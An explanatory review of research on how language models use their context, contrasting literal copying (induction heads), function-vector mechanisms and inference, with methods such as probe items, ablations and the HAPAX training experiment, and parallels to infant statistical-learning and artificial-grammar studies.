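# Telling pattern continuation from inference in what language models do with their context

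## Two explanations of the same behaviour

A language model is a computer program that computes how likely each word or word fragment is to come next in a passage. Its output depends heavily on its context, meaning the text it has read so far. A few worked examples, an instruction or a record of earlier actions can change its behaviour immediately. The model may be continuing a pattern by a procedure that works on any symbols, or it may have inferred the rule, task or goal behind the text. These two processes often produce the same output, but their outputs differ when the model meets a case that the text did not cover.

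Suppose the context is "ga ti ga, li na li, wo fe ...". A plausible next syllable is "wo", and a model could arrive at it in several ways. It could repeat a recent syllable, which would often give "wo" because "wo" and "fe" are the two most recent. It could match the third syllable of the group to the first, as in the earlier groups, a pattern psychologists write as ABA. Or it could infer that someone seems to be teaching a rule by example, and predict what the teacher would write next. Anyone who sees only the "wo" cannot tell which procedure produced it.

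### How a language model uses its context

A language model reads and predicts text as tokens. A token may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and the model takes in each one as a single symbol, whatever letters it contains. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) illustrates this with numbers. Common numbers such as 100 and 99 are single tokens, so the model receives a sum like 100100100 + 999999 in awkward chunks, and what looks like bad arithmetic often results from the chunking.

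Given a sequence of tokens w1, ..., wm−1, a language model computes the conditional probability P(w | w1, ..., wm−1) for every token w in its vocabulary. According to the entry on large language models in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the system generates text by drawing one token from this distribution, appending it to the sequence and repeating the computation on the longer sequence. The model's earlier output therefore becomes part of its context.

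Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Their central operation is attention, which has its own entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. For each token, the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of the other tokens, turns the match scores into weights, and uses them to compute a weighted sum of the values. Many attention heads do this in parallel, and different heads can track different relations between tokens. Some, called induction heads, copy from earlier in the context.

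Training adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, until it predicts real text well. In-context learning is a change in behaviour that comes from the context alone, without any change to the weights. In the standard example, a model is given "hello->bonjour, thank you->merci, goodbye->" and continues with "au revoir". *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) extends the term to any case in which earlier text improves later predictions, from holding one item in memory to following an instruction or playing a role. Under this definition, calling a behaviour in-context learning does not explain how the model produces it.

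### A ladder of explanations

The table orders five explanations by how much each credits to the model. The example contexts are invented.

| Explanation | What the prediction depends on | Example context | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | What followed the same token earlier | "Dr Velk arrived late. Everyone blamed Dr" | "Velk" |
| Abstract pattern continuation | The arrangement of same and different tokens | "ga ti ga, li na li, wo fe" | "wo" |
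| Recognising a task known from training | The kind of inputs and the kind of labels | "I loved every minute: positive. Warm and funny: negative. A dreary mess: negative. A joy from start to finish:" | "positive" |
| Learning a new task | Which input goes with which label | "I loved every minute: @. Warm and funny: @. A dreary mess: #. A joy from start to finish:" | "@" |
| Inferring the purpose behind the text | Why someone wrote it | "ga ti ga, yes. li na li, yes. wo fe fe," | "no" |

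Neither literal copying nor abstract pattern continuation depends on what the tokens mean or why the text exists. In the other three explanations, the model uses the context as evidence to infer something that is not stated explicitly.

Even when copying, language models only approximate a strictly symbol-blind procedure, which would handle rare and common tokens equally well. In *Illusion or Algorithm?*, Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) had models repeat sequences of randomly chosen tokens, which the models cannot have memorised. Every Pythia model with more than 400 million parameters (adjustable weights) was nearly perfect, but accuracy fell when the tokens were rare. It also fell when the experimenters put different random filler inside the two occurrences of the sequence. With ten filler tokens, the largest Pythia model dropped from 99.9% to 70.7%.

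The line between recognising a task and learning one comes from Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*. Recognition, as they define it, uses the inputs and the labels but ignores which label belongs to which input:

P(y | x, pairs) = P(y | x, inputs, labels)

Here x is the new input and y its predicted label. Shuffling the labels among the examples does not change the prediction. Pan and colleagues tested three older model families (GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT) on 16 classification datasets. With random labels, which allow only recognition, accuracy was above chance even in small models and hardly rose with size. When the labels were arbitrary symbols, which require learning, accuracy rose with both model size and the number of examples. Given 16 examples, the 66-billion-parameter OPT model and the largest GPT-3 did as well with arbitrary symbols as with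 the correct labels.

The two behave differently as models grow, which is decent evidence that they are distinct. But Pan and colleagues caution that a model that handles arbitrary symbols may be mapping them back onto concepts from its training, which would be an advanced form of recognition.

Inference about purpose is the hardest kind to tell apart from pattern continuation. Lampinen and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a model translated better after a prompt announcing that a "masterful French translator" was about to translate a phrase than after a prompt with a few examples. The model may have worked out what sort of writer the text called for. But the word "masterful" may also tend to precede good translations in ordinary prose, which would be enough to explain the result.

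A test by Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, gets closer. They gave models 90 to 102 biographical facts about a famous historical figure, each too generic to identify anyone. They then asked for the person's name and for other facts missing from the list, such as the name of the person's doctor, so the models could not copy the answers. But a model could work out whom a text describes without knowing what the text is for. The "yes, yes, no" example in the table has a weakness too. Marked exercises are common on the web, so a model might write "no" because it recognises the format.

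### An abstract rule has no content

A model that succeeds with ABA has gone beyond the particular syllables, but this doesn't by itself show understanding, because the rule concerns only which items are the same, not what they mean. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates this by using the rule ABBA with two vocabularies that share no words, so that it appears as "cat dog dog cat" in one and "oil pig pig oil" in the other.

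Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran an experiment that was essentially the "ga ti ga" context. They showed Llama3-70B, an openly available model, two complete examples of either ABA or ABB and an unfinished third. The model completed 95% of the items correctly. The tokens were random and none appeared in more than one example, so learned associations between particular tokens could not have helped. The researchers reasonably take the result as strong evidence that the model processes something like symbols. Psychologists had earlier drawn a similar conclusion about people from experiments with infants.

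A model can have that ability without knowing what the sequence is for. *In-Context Algebra* (2025) studies transformers trained on algebra problems in which each symbol's meaning changes from one problem to the next, and describes them as handling tokens as variables "without knowing their underlying meaning". The string "wo fe wo" could belong to a grammar lesson, a nursery song or a list of passwords, and a model that continues the ABA pattern will get the last syllable right in all three. The text that should come next depends on the purpose, and might be a quiz, a second verse or a warning to keep the list secret. Accuracy on ABA doesn't show whether the model would get that text right.

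### Probe items

An experimenter can separate two explanations that agree on all ordinary continuations only by building a probe item, a case on which they disagree. In a very simple example from Wen and colleagues, the context holds three solved sums, 8 − 7 = 1, 1 + 1 = 2 and 192 − 189 = 3, followed by 68 − 60. The three given answers fit both explanations, but a model that continues the run of answers will output 4, while one that does the arithmetic will output 8.

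Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, built a more elaborate probe from made-up words. Each context defines four endings: say, "-il" for small, "-or" for big, "-um" for one and "-nak" for many. It then shows three of the four combinations on invented stems, including "big one zud = zud-or-um", and asks for the missing combination, "big many wug". Applying the definitions gives "wug-or-nak". Reusing the endings of the closest example gives "wug-or-um". Words and endings change in every prompt, so the model cannot fall back on a fixed vocabulary. The score compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the two candidates:

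P(copy) = p(copied answer) / [p(copied answer) + p(correct answer)]

A value above one half means the model prefers the copied form. Of 17 models, six scored at least 0.70, eight scored at most 0.30, and three fell in between. On an ordinary test of in-context learning, copying the form and applying the definitions would usually have led to the same answer.

A probe item can distinguish only between explanations that its designer thought of. An answer of 8 is evidence that the model was not just continuing the run 1, 2, 3. It does not show whether the model recognised subtraction from its training or learned it from the examples, and it is no evidence of whether the model understood why someone had written out the sums.

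### From looking time to token probability

Infants and animals cannot explain what they are doing, so psychologists who study them test explanations by changing the conditions and observing the behaviour. Frank (2023), in *Baby steps in evaluating the capacities of large language models*, recommends using the methods of developmental psychology to find out what abstractions lie behind a model's behaviour. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell makes a similar case in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay based on a 2025 conference lecture. She retells the story of Clever Hans, a German horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. Official investigators declared the ability genuine in 1904. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then found that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer or when Hans could not see the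 questioner's face. Neither condition should have mattered if Hans could calculate. He had been reading the questioner's expression to know when to stop tapping.

Research on infants offers a less tidy example, in which a control experiment cast doubt on a claim without settling the question. In a 2007 study, which Mitchell also recounts, babies watched one puppet help a climber up a hill and another push the climber down, and nearly all of them reached for the helper. Another group noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill, but only in the helping scenes. When they moved the bounce to the hindering scenes, the babies preferred the hinderer. The original team objected that the new scenes had obscured the climber's goal. In 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference either way.

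Failures should be interpreted as cautiously as successes. Voudouris and colleagues cite early studies that concluded dogs cannot keep track of hidden objects. The dogs had been following the container that carried the reward, and later tests with other measures suggest that dogs do have this ability.

A language model will answer if asked how it solved a problem, but its answers are of limited use. Mitchell's group gave abstract grid puzzles to OpenAI's o3 and two other reasoning models and asked each to state the rule it had used. When a model's solution was correct, its stated rule was the intended one only about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people.

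Much of the research on infant reasoning relies on looking time, because babies tend to look longer at events they do not expect, as Yeung, Denison and Johnson (2016) note in *Infants’ Looking to Surprising Events*. Their own experiment shows how crude the measure can be. Infants of 8 to 11 months saw a coloured ball come out of a container in which none, half or all of the balls had that colour. Looking time to the whole scene did not vary with the odds, but the time infants spent looking at particular parts of it did. *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain* also points out that an unexpected event must differ visibly from an expected one, so the visual difference alone, rather than surprise, may hold the infant's gaze.

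In *The Goldilocks Effect*, Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012) showed 7- and 8-month-olds sequences of objects appearing from behind boxes. They measured how surprising each event was by using an idealised statistical learner to estimate its probability p from the events before it. The surprisal of an event is −log2 p, so an event with probability one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with probability one eighth has 3 bits. Infants were most likely to look away when surprisal was very low or very high. In the first experiment, they were least likely to look away at around 1.25 bits. *Macaques preferentially attend to intermediately surprising information* applies the same measure to monkeys.

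A language model gives this quantity directly, as −log2 P(token | context), because the probability is its output. In infant studies, the probability comes from the experimenter's idealised learner, and looking is an indirect sign of what the infant expects. Looking is also harder to interpret. An infant may look away because an event is too dull or too baffling, whereas a higher token probability always means that the model predicts that token more strongly.

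Researchers can therefore compare the probabilities a model gives to two candidate answers, much as the puppet studies offered babies two puppets to reach for. Wen and colleagues do this to avoid mistaking a model's trouble with the answer format for trouble with the task. However, Hu (2026) warns in *AI Model Evaluation* that reading a model's internal values and prompting it for an answer can lead to drastically different conclusions about its abilities. A probability alone also doesn't explain why a model favours an answer. Counting and arithmetic both predict 3 after "192 − 189 =", so a high probability for 3 favours neither explanation. After "68 − 60 =", counting predicts 4 and arithmetic predicts 8, so comparing the probabilities of those answers shows which explanation fits better.

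## How transformers copy from their context

In small transformers, researchers have traced literal copying to particular attention heads and worked out from the weights how those heads do it. For example, the heads lead the model to write "Velk" after a second "Dr" if "Dr Velk" appeared earlier. For several years, the same heads were also the leading explanation of in-context learning in general. But later experiments showed that a model can lose most of its ability to copy and still learn tasks from examples in its context.

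### The induction circuit

In the sequence A B C A B, where each letter stands for a token, C comes next if the pattern repeats. Two attention heads in different layers produce that prediction together, and researchers call the pair an induction circuit.

The head in the earlier layer is a previous-token head. At every position it attends to the token immediately before and adds information about that token to the current position. The network's representation of the third token, C, therefore includes the information that B came just before it.

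The head in the later layer is the induction head. At the fifth position, the current token is B, and the head's query matches keys that carry the information "preceded by B". Only the third position has a matching key, so the head attends to the C there. Its output then raises the logit of C, the raw score from which the model computes that token's probability. Without the previous-token head, a search for B would lead to the earlier B at the second position instead of the C that followed it.

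Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) point out in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that the procedure is the same whatever A and B are, so it works even on sequences unlike the training data. They also tested why the procedure takes two layers. Ordinary one-layer transformers never form induction heads and gain little from a long context. They changed the architecture so that each key could mix in the preceding token's key, which removed the need for a previous-token head in an earlier layer. One-layer models then began to benefit from context as deeper ones do.

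The details vary between models. Olsson and colleagues saw signs in GPT-2 of a version in which the earlier head passes on the position of the previous B and the induction head attends one place further along. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, describes the mechanism in larger networks as more complex but built on the same principle. Yang, Campbell and colleagues, who ran the ABA experiment on Llama3-70B, also describe "symbolic" induction heads that work on abstract variables.

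### How researchers score a head

To find induction heads, researchers give a model a run of random tokens, repeat the run, and record where each head attends the second time through. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, compute the prefix-matching score of a head on a run of s tokens as

score = [1 / (s − 1)] × Σ A(s + i → i + 1), summed over i = 1, ..., s − 1

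Here A(s + i → i + 1) is the share of attention that the head gives, at the second occurrence of the i-th token, to the token that followed the first occurrence. In A B C A B, s is 3 and the sum has two terms, the attention from the second A to the first B and the attention from the second B to the C. A head that puts 90% and 70% of its attention in those places scores 0.8. Because the tokens are random, the model can predict the second run only by using the first.

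The prefix-matching score measures where a head attends but not what its output does. Olsson and colleagues therefore also required an induction head to copy, meaning that its output must raise the logit of the token it attends to. One head in their 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.85 for prefix matching but only 0.20 for copying. Given the same sentence in English, French and German, it attended to the matching words in the earlier languages and contributed to the correct translation. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which traces heads back to their training data, similarly reports that a score based on attention alone was worse at picking out the examples that promote induction than one that included the head's output.

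### The 2022 claim

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads, or circuits like them, might perform most in-context learning in transformers of any size. They measured in-context learning through loss, the penalty −ln P that a model incurs when it gives the correct token probability P. If context helps, loss should be lower late in a passage than early on, so they compared the 50th token with the 500th:

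token-loss difference = loss at token 50 − loss at token 500

The study covered 34 models. In those with more than one layer, this difference jumped from under 0.15 to about 0.4 early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. A fall of 0.4 in loss means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability. Induction heads formed during the same period of training.

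After the jump, a model given the opening of the first Harry Potter novel predicted the end of "The Dursleys" much better, because the phrase recurs in the passage. It became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because both earlier uses of "Mrs" had come before "Dursley" and it now predicted "Dursley" again. Better predictions alone could have many explanations, but literal copying would cause this mistake.

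The researchers then used ablation, switching off a component to see what depended on it. In small models built only from attention layers, switching off the induction heads removed almost all of the token-loss difference. They had no such ablations for their largest models, where the evidence was mainly correlational.

Olsson and colleagues found that some induction heads in the 13-billion-parameter model go beyond literal copying. In one test, each line paired a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit and ended in a number for that combination of categories, as in "March fish: 0" and "blue cherry: 3". One head gave about 65% of its attention to earlier lines with the same combination, and often gave little attention to lines that shared a word but had a different combination. This made it plausible that a looser form of copying could account for much more than repeated text. Olsson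 and colleagues called their evidence preliminary and indirect, and warned that other mechanisms might have formed during the same period of training.

### Function vectors and concept-level copying

Literal copying cannot complete "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", because Cairo does not appear in the context. Todd and colleagues (2024) and, concurrently, Hendel and colleagues reported a mechanism that could. Yin and Steinhardt describe the method in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) and use it to compare the two kinds of head.

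The method begins with many prompts for one task, such as naming capitals, and averages each head's output over them. The experimenter then shuffles the answers within the prompts, so that the examples no longer demonstrate the task, and replaces one head's output with its average from the intact prompts. The head's function-vector score is the resulting gain in the probability of the correct answer:

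FV score = P(correct | shuffled prompt, output replaced) − P(correct | shuffled prompt)

The task's function vector is the sum of the averaged outputs of the highest-scoring heads. Yin and Steinhardt inserted such vectors into models reading shuffled prompts, and in most of the models this restored most of the accuracy that intact examples give. The vector seems to encode something like "name the capital" without containing any particular capital.

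Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Removing induction heads lowered accuracy on tasks learned from examples. But heads that score high as one type tend to score fairly high as the other, so some of the drop could have come from heads that act as both. The researchers repeated the experiment but spared the top 2% of function-vector heads. In models above a billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads lowered accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still lowered accuracy substantially.

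The result reversed when the measure was the token-loss difference. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this difference more than removing function-vector heads did. Much of the conflict with the 2022 claim therefore came from using "in-context learning" to name two different measurements.

The balance also depends on how a model is built. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) examines models that gain layers during training and models that run the same layers repeatedly. Even with the top function-vector heads left in place, removing induction heads cost these models more few-shot accuracy than it cost an ordinary baseline. ("Few-shot" means that the prompt contains a few worked examples.)

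Transformers may copy in more than one way. In 2025 Feucht and colleagues described concept induction heads, which copy whole lexical units, whereas ordinary induction heads copy single tokens. "Dursley", for instance, spans several tokens, so an ordinary induction head has to copy it one token at a time. Yang and colleagues, who devised the made-up-word test, summarise the finding as separate routes for token-level and concept-level copying. Disabling one route may therefore leave the other working.

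### HAPAX: training a model not to copy

Ablating induction heads in a trained model cannot show whether the model needed them during training, but some evidence suggests it did. In the Pythia models, Yin and Steinhardt saw induction heads appear around training step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had started out with high induction scores, while no heads shifted the other way. Induction might therefore help models develop the more abstract function-vector mechanism.

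Şahin and colleagues tested this by changing the training. Their method, HAPAX, takes its name from *hapax legomena*, the linguists' term for words that occur only once in a text. It leaves the text alone but stops rewarding predictions that an induction circuit could make. If x_j is the token at position j, the training loss ignores that position whenever

(x_{i−1}, x_i) = (x_{j−1}, x_j) for some earlier position i

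In "the red door and the red car", HAPAX excludes the second "red" from the loss because "the red" has occurred before. It includes "car" because "red car" is new. Copying would predict "door" there, which increases the loss. HAPAX therefore penalizes plain copying as well as removing the reward for it, because copying is wrong at every included position where the previous token has appeared before.

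The team trained two one-billion-parameter models from scratch on 41.7 billion tokens, one in the standard way and one with HAPAX, whose mask covered 31.7% of the tokens. Losing that much training signal could itself damage a model, so the researchers also trained a control that ignored the same number of randomly chosen positions. At step 5,000 they tested all three on repeating random sequences. The standard model was right 93.7% of the time, the random-mask control 93.5% and the HAPAX model 13.3%. The loss of copying therefore came from which positions the mask covered rather than how many. The researchers stopped the control run at that step for lack of computing power, but copying had emerged in the standard model by then.

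The internal measurements are consistent with this. In the standard model, 12 of 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8 at some point in training, most of them in a sudden burst. In the HAPAX model, only one head did, and its score rose gradually.

The main test used 34 tasks that normally require an answer from outside the context, such as giving the past tense of a verb or the capital of a country. Each prompt contained five examples. The researchers ran every task once with examples drawn in the usual way and once with examples chosen so that none of their answers matched the correct answer to the test question. The table gives average accuracy in per cent at the end of training.

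| Type of task | Standard model, usual examples | HAPAX, usual examples | Standard model, answer excluded | HAPAX, answer excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and spelling (8 tasks) | 28.6 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 39.9 |
| Factual knowledge (11) | 18.1 | 18.8 | 12.4 | 21.4 |
| Translation into English (8) | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Classifying or answering from a passage (3) | 39.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 |
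| All 34 tasks | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |

The two models performed almost equally well with the usual examples, but HAPAX did much better when the answer was excluded, outperforming the other model on 26 of the 28 tasks where they differed significantly. Both models began to improve on these tasks at about the same point in training, so the stepping stone was not necessary, at least for tasks of this kind. Function-vector heads still formed in the HAPAX model, and removing them still hurt its performance.

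HAPAX's lead in the last column overstates its ability to learn tasks, though. Its average rose from 19.5% to 22.1% when the correct answer was removed from the examples. A model trained to avoid repetition would gain from this, because every answer it could repeat is now wrong, but a model that was merely unable to copy should not. The fairest comparison is on translation and word forms, where answers rarely recur among the examples and the two conditions give almost identical scores. HAPAX still led there, by 1.8 percentage points on translation and about 9.5 on word forms, although neither model could translate much.

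The main comparison uses a single random seed, the number that fixes a model's starting weights and other chance elements of training. Two more pairs of runs, with other seeds and on different hardware, showed the same general pattern. So did a pair of larger models with 2.8 billion parameters each, in which HAPAX scored 30.3% and the other model scored 18.4% with the answer excluded.

### Keeping the answer out of the examples

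The target-excluded condition is useful well beyond HAPAX. In one of the 34 tasks, the model must name the instrument a musician plays, and the dataset contains only four different answers. The five examples in the prompt often include the right instrument, so a model can score by repeating one of their labels. The standard model scored 23.9% with the usual examples and 0.0% when those examples left out the correct instrument. Anyone who saw only the 23.9% might conclude that the model had some grasp of the task.

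To run the control, the experimenter only has to draw the examples from items with a different answer and repeat the test, without retraining the model or examining its internals. Yet researchers commonly draw few-shot examples at random, as was done for the usual prompts in this experiment. Averaged over all 34 tasks, the standard model's score fell by about a quarter when the examples excluded the correct answer.

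This control works less well when a task has very few possible answers. If the only labels are "positive" and "negative", excluding the correct one leaves five examples that all carry the wrong one, and nothing in the prompt shows what the other label is called. A model could then score low because it read the examples in a reasonable way. Tasks with many possible answers, such as capitals or past tenses, avoid this problem. Even then, the control only rules out that the model copied the answer, and the model may still have recognised the task from its training.

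### Why falling loss mostly measures copying

Şahin and colleagues also measured the token-loss difference. In the standard model it rose suddenly, as in the 2022 study. In the HAPAX model it got worse during training, even as accuracy on the 34 tasks improved. They then recalculated the difference using only passages in which copying could predict neither the 50th nor the 500th token. The standard model's jump disappeared, and the two models became statistically indistinguishable.

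The likely reason is that documents repeat themselves. At the 500th token, a model has ten times as much text to copy from as it had at the 50th, so a mechanism that only copied would still lower the loss as the text went on. Godey and Artzi (2026) report in *Copy-Paste Language Models* that about 60% of tokens in a widely used training corpus have already appeared in the same 4,000-token context.

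Overall loss can mislead in the same way. At step 5,000 the loss on held-out text was 2.67 for the standard model, 2.70 for the random-mask control and 3.76 for HAPAX, which means the HAPAX model typically gave the correct token about a third of the probability that the standard model did. Yet the two models finished training with nearly the same scores on the 34 tasks with the usual examples. A loss that falls at later positions in the context shows that the model uses earlier text, but is weak evidence that it has inferred anything from that text.

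### Copying with fewer induction heads

Godey and Artzi built models that copy through a dedicated part. Alongside the usual probabilities over the whole vocabulary, a copy-paste language model has a second output, called the copy head, that points to a position in the context and proposes the token found there. The final probability of a token v is a mixture of the two:

P(v) = (1 − λ) × P_vocabulary(v) + λ × P_copy(v)

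P_copy(v) is the total weight the copy head gives to earlier positions holding v. The model sets λ separately at each step, so it can rely on the copy head for a repeated name and ignore it for a new word.

Godey and Artzi tested models of 1.7 billion parameters on repeated random tokens. The copy-paste versions with access to the full context repeated the sequences almost perfectly at every length, although their ordinary attention layers contained few induction heads. On sequences of 128 tokens, those layers had 4 heads with an induction score above 0.3, against 13 to 15 in the conventional models. The conventional models copied less well as the sequences grew longer. At 2,048 tokens, well within its training range, the conventional model with full attention did worse than uniform guessing over the vocabulary. Counting induction heads would therefore have ranked the models' copying ability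 in the wrong order.

These models still perform the matching step, because the copy head also compares the current position with earlier ones. But this comparison happens outside the layers where researchers usually count heads. Godey and Artzi tested models with up to 1.7 billion parameters, and repeated the training with several seeds only at 135 million.

Before settling on HAPAX, Şahin and colleagues tried penalising the prefix-matching pattern directly during training. The prefix-matching scores fell, but the model went on copying random sequences because its heads learned to pick up the same information from a position one step away.

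### Scores, ablations and what a model depends on

A head's strong induction score doesn't show that the model needs that head. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) added copying examples to the early training text of models with up to one billion parameters, then gradually phased them out. Each example was 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 tokens. In the two smaller model sizes, induction heads appeared two or three layers earlier than in models trained only on natural text. Few-shot results on standard benchmarks hardly changed. On a set of simple tasks, such as capitalising a word or choosing an item from a list, the best one-billion-parameter model was the one trained only on natural text.

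Sabry and Belz then removed the top 2% of induction heads in each layer. At one billion parameters, performance on the simple tasks fell by 19.5% in the natural-text model and by 14.5% in the model that had practised copying. Removing the same number of random heads lowered it by 4.0% and 2.6%. They concluded that the extra practice had produced spare copying heads rather than a mechanism the model relied on more heavily. Based on these figures, which are averaged over three seeds, induction heads seem to matter more than Yin and Steinhardt concluded. But the removed heads were chosen only by their induction scores, so some may also have carried function vectors.

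Components can also compensate for one another. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* describes a 160-million-parameter model in which some induction heads grew stronger when others were weakened, which did not happen in a 14-million-parameter model. A small effect from removing one head may therefore mean only that another head can perform the same function.

All these interventions used models of at most 7 billion parameters, and most used far smaller ones. The results may differ in the most capable current models, which are much larger, since Yin and Steinhardt found that function-vector heads mattered more relative to induction heads as models grew.

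Suppressing copying does not produce inference either. Yang and colleagues further trained a 360-million-parameter model while penalising the ten heads that most favoured the copied answer in their made-up-word test. Those heads almost stopped attending to the closest example's ending, but the model still never wrote the correct form. In released models, switching off copy-favouring heads made the copied answer less likely but did not enable the models to combine the definitions. For example, a model may stop preferring the copied "wug-or-um" but still be unable to produce the correct "wug-or-nak".

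## Matching test items on their surface statistics

Researchers can switch off parts of a model to see what it depends on. Psychologists cannot do that to an infant, so they change the test items instead. They build two sets that match on one simple property, such as how often the learner has encountered each item, but differ on another. If the learner still tells the sets apart, the matched property cannot be the reason. The method also works on language models, with one extra precaution.

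### Words in a stream of syllables

Speech has no reliable pauses between words, so infants need another way to learn that "pretty baby" contains "pretty" and "baby" rather than "tyba". *Statistical learning by 8-month-old infants* (Saffran, Aslin and Newport, 1996) tested whether the order of the syllables is enough. Infants heard two minutes of a made-up language in a monotone synthetic voice, without pauses or stress. For half the infants, the language consisted of the words "pabiku", "tibudo", "golatu" and "daropi" in random order.

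The only clue to the word boundaries was the transitional probability, which measures how reliably one syllable follows another:

transitional probability of Y after X = (number of times XY occurs) / (number of times X occurs)

At 270 syllables a minute, two minutes of speech contain 180 three-syllable words, or about 45 of each of the four words. The syllable "go" occurs only in "golatu", so "la" always follows it, and the transitional probability from "go" to "la" is 45/45 = 1. The syllable "pi" ends "daropi", and any of the other three words can come next, so "go" follows "pi" about 15 times, which gives 15/45 = 0.33. A drop in transitional probability marks the end of a word.

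The test compared words with part-words, which span the boundary between two words. For example, "pigola" joins the end of "daropi" to the start of "golatu". The infants had heard it, but one of its syllable transitions has a probability of only 0.33. When an infant turned towards a blinking light, a loudspeaker repeated one test item until the infant looked away for two seconds or had looked for 15 seconds. The 24 infants listened to part-words for 7.60 seconds on average and to words for 6.77. The difference is small but statistically significant, and it suggests the part-words sounded newer to them.

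The other half of the infants learned a language in which "pigola" was a word and "pabiku" a part-word. All the infants heard the same test items, so a general liking for the sound of "pigola" could not have produced the result.

An induction head could supply the same information by literal copying. In the earlier text, "go" is always followed by "la", whereas "pi" has three different continuations. A model could therefore pass this test without any grasp of meaning.

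### Equal counts, different probabilities

The infants had heard "pabiku" about 45 times and "pigola" about 15 times, so they might just have remembered which three-syllable sequences were common. Aslin, Saffran and Newport removed this difference in a 1998 follow-up, *Computation of Conditional Probability Statistics by 8-Month-Old Infants*, by making the tested words and part-words equally frequent.

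One way to do this is to make some words more common than others. Suppose two common words occur 90 times each and two rarer words 45 times each. If one common word follows the other half the time, the part-word across that boundary occurs 45 times, as often as a rarer word. The transitional probability at the boundary is 45/90 = 0.5, but within the rarer word it is 45/45 = 1. Counting syllable pairs would not favor the rarer word either, because one pair in the part-word lies inside a common word and occurs 90 times.

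Infants again listened longer to the part-words, as Johnson (2020) recounts in *Mechanisms of Statistical Learning in Infancy*. This ruled out the frequency of the whole sequence as the explanation. Transitional probability could explain the result, but so could some related measures. For example, dividing the number of times XY occurs by the frequency of Y instead of X would still give the words in the illustration a score of 1 and the boundary a score of 0.5.

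Aslin and Saffran (2025) report in *Statistical learning*, a review written almost three decades later, that follow-up studies confirmed the role of transitional probabilities, but that learners can also use the frequency of syllable pairs. They add that an infinite number of statistics could describe any body of input. A matched test therefore rules out only the statistics that its designer matched.

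### Familiar fragments in artificial grammars

Unlike the syllable stream, whose words never changed, a grammar allows new combinations. In 1967 the psychologist Arthur Reber introduced a way to study how people learn a grammar. *Synthetic Grammar Learning* (Perruchet and Pacteau, 1990) describes the usual procedure, in which people study letter strings such as MTTVRX and VXVT, then judge whether new strings follow the same rules. The rules form a finite-state grammar, a diagram of points joined by lettered arrows. A string is grammatical if a path from the entrance to an exit spells it out. Most people do better than chance without being able to state the rules, and Reber concluded that they had unconsciously abstracted the grammar.

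Gomez and Gerken (1999), in *Artificial grammar learning by 1-year-olds leads to specific and abstract knowledge*, adapted the method for infants about a year old. The infants heard strings of nonsense words, such as "vot pel jic", for less than two minutes on average. After a five-minute break, they heard new strings, some of which broke the rules. Each experiment tested 16 infants.

| How the ungrammatical strings differed | Listening time, grammatical (s) | Listening time, ungrammatical (s) | Infants who listened longer to grammatical strings |
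|---|---|---|---|
| First and last words swapped | 6.71 | 4.61 | 10 |
| Illegal word pairs inside the string | 8.00 | 5.99 | 12 |
| Made by another grammar with the same first and last words | 8.82 | 6.45 | 13 |
| Made by another grammar, and all words replaced before the test | 6.67 | 5.18 | 12 |

These infants listened longer to the familiar kind of string, while those in the 1996 study listened longer to the less familiar kind. A difference in either direction shows that infants can tell the two kinds apart, but not how they do it.

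A learner can recognise a new grammatical string without knowing the grammar, because the string may be made of familiar fragments. In Gomez and Gerken's experiment with illegal word pairs, the average transitional probability was 0.42 in the grammatical test strings and 0.01 in the ungrammatical ones, so a learner who knew only which words can be neighbours would have done well. Gomez and Gerken designed the experiment to test knowledge of word pairs, and they interpret the results that way.

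Perruchet and Pacteau tested how well adults can judge new strings from knowledge of letter pairs alone. Two groups of students studied 20 grammatical strings, and a third studied only the letter pairs from those strings, in matching proportions. Although the third group had not studied any whole strings, its judgements of new strings did not differ from those of the other groups. Perruchet and Pacteau excluded strings with an illegal first or last letter from their claim, because earlier work had already shown that people learn which letters can begin and end a string.

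In a second experiment, some ungrammatical strings contained illegal pairs, while others contained only legal pairs in the wrong places. When all the pairs were legal, people's judgements were extremely poor, though still better than chance. Most of their success on the usual test had apparently come from knowing which pairs were legal.

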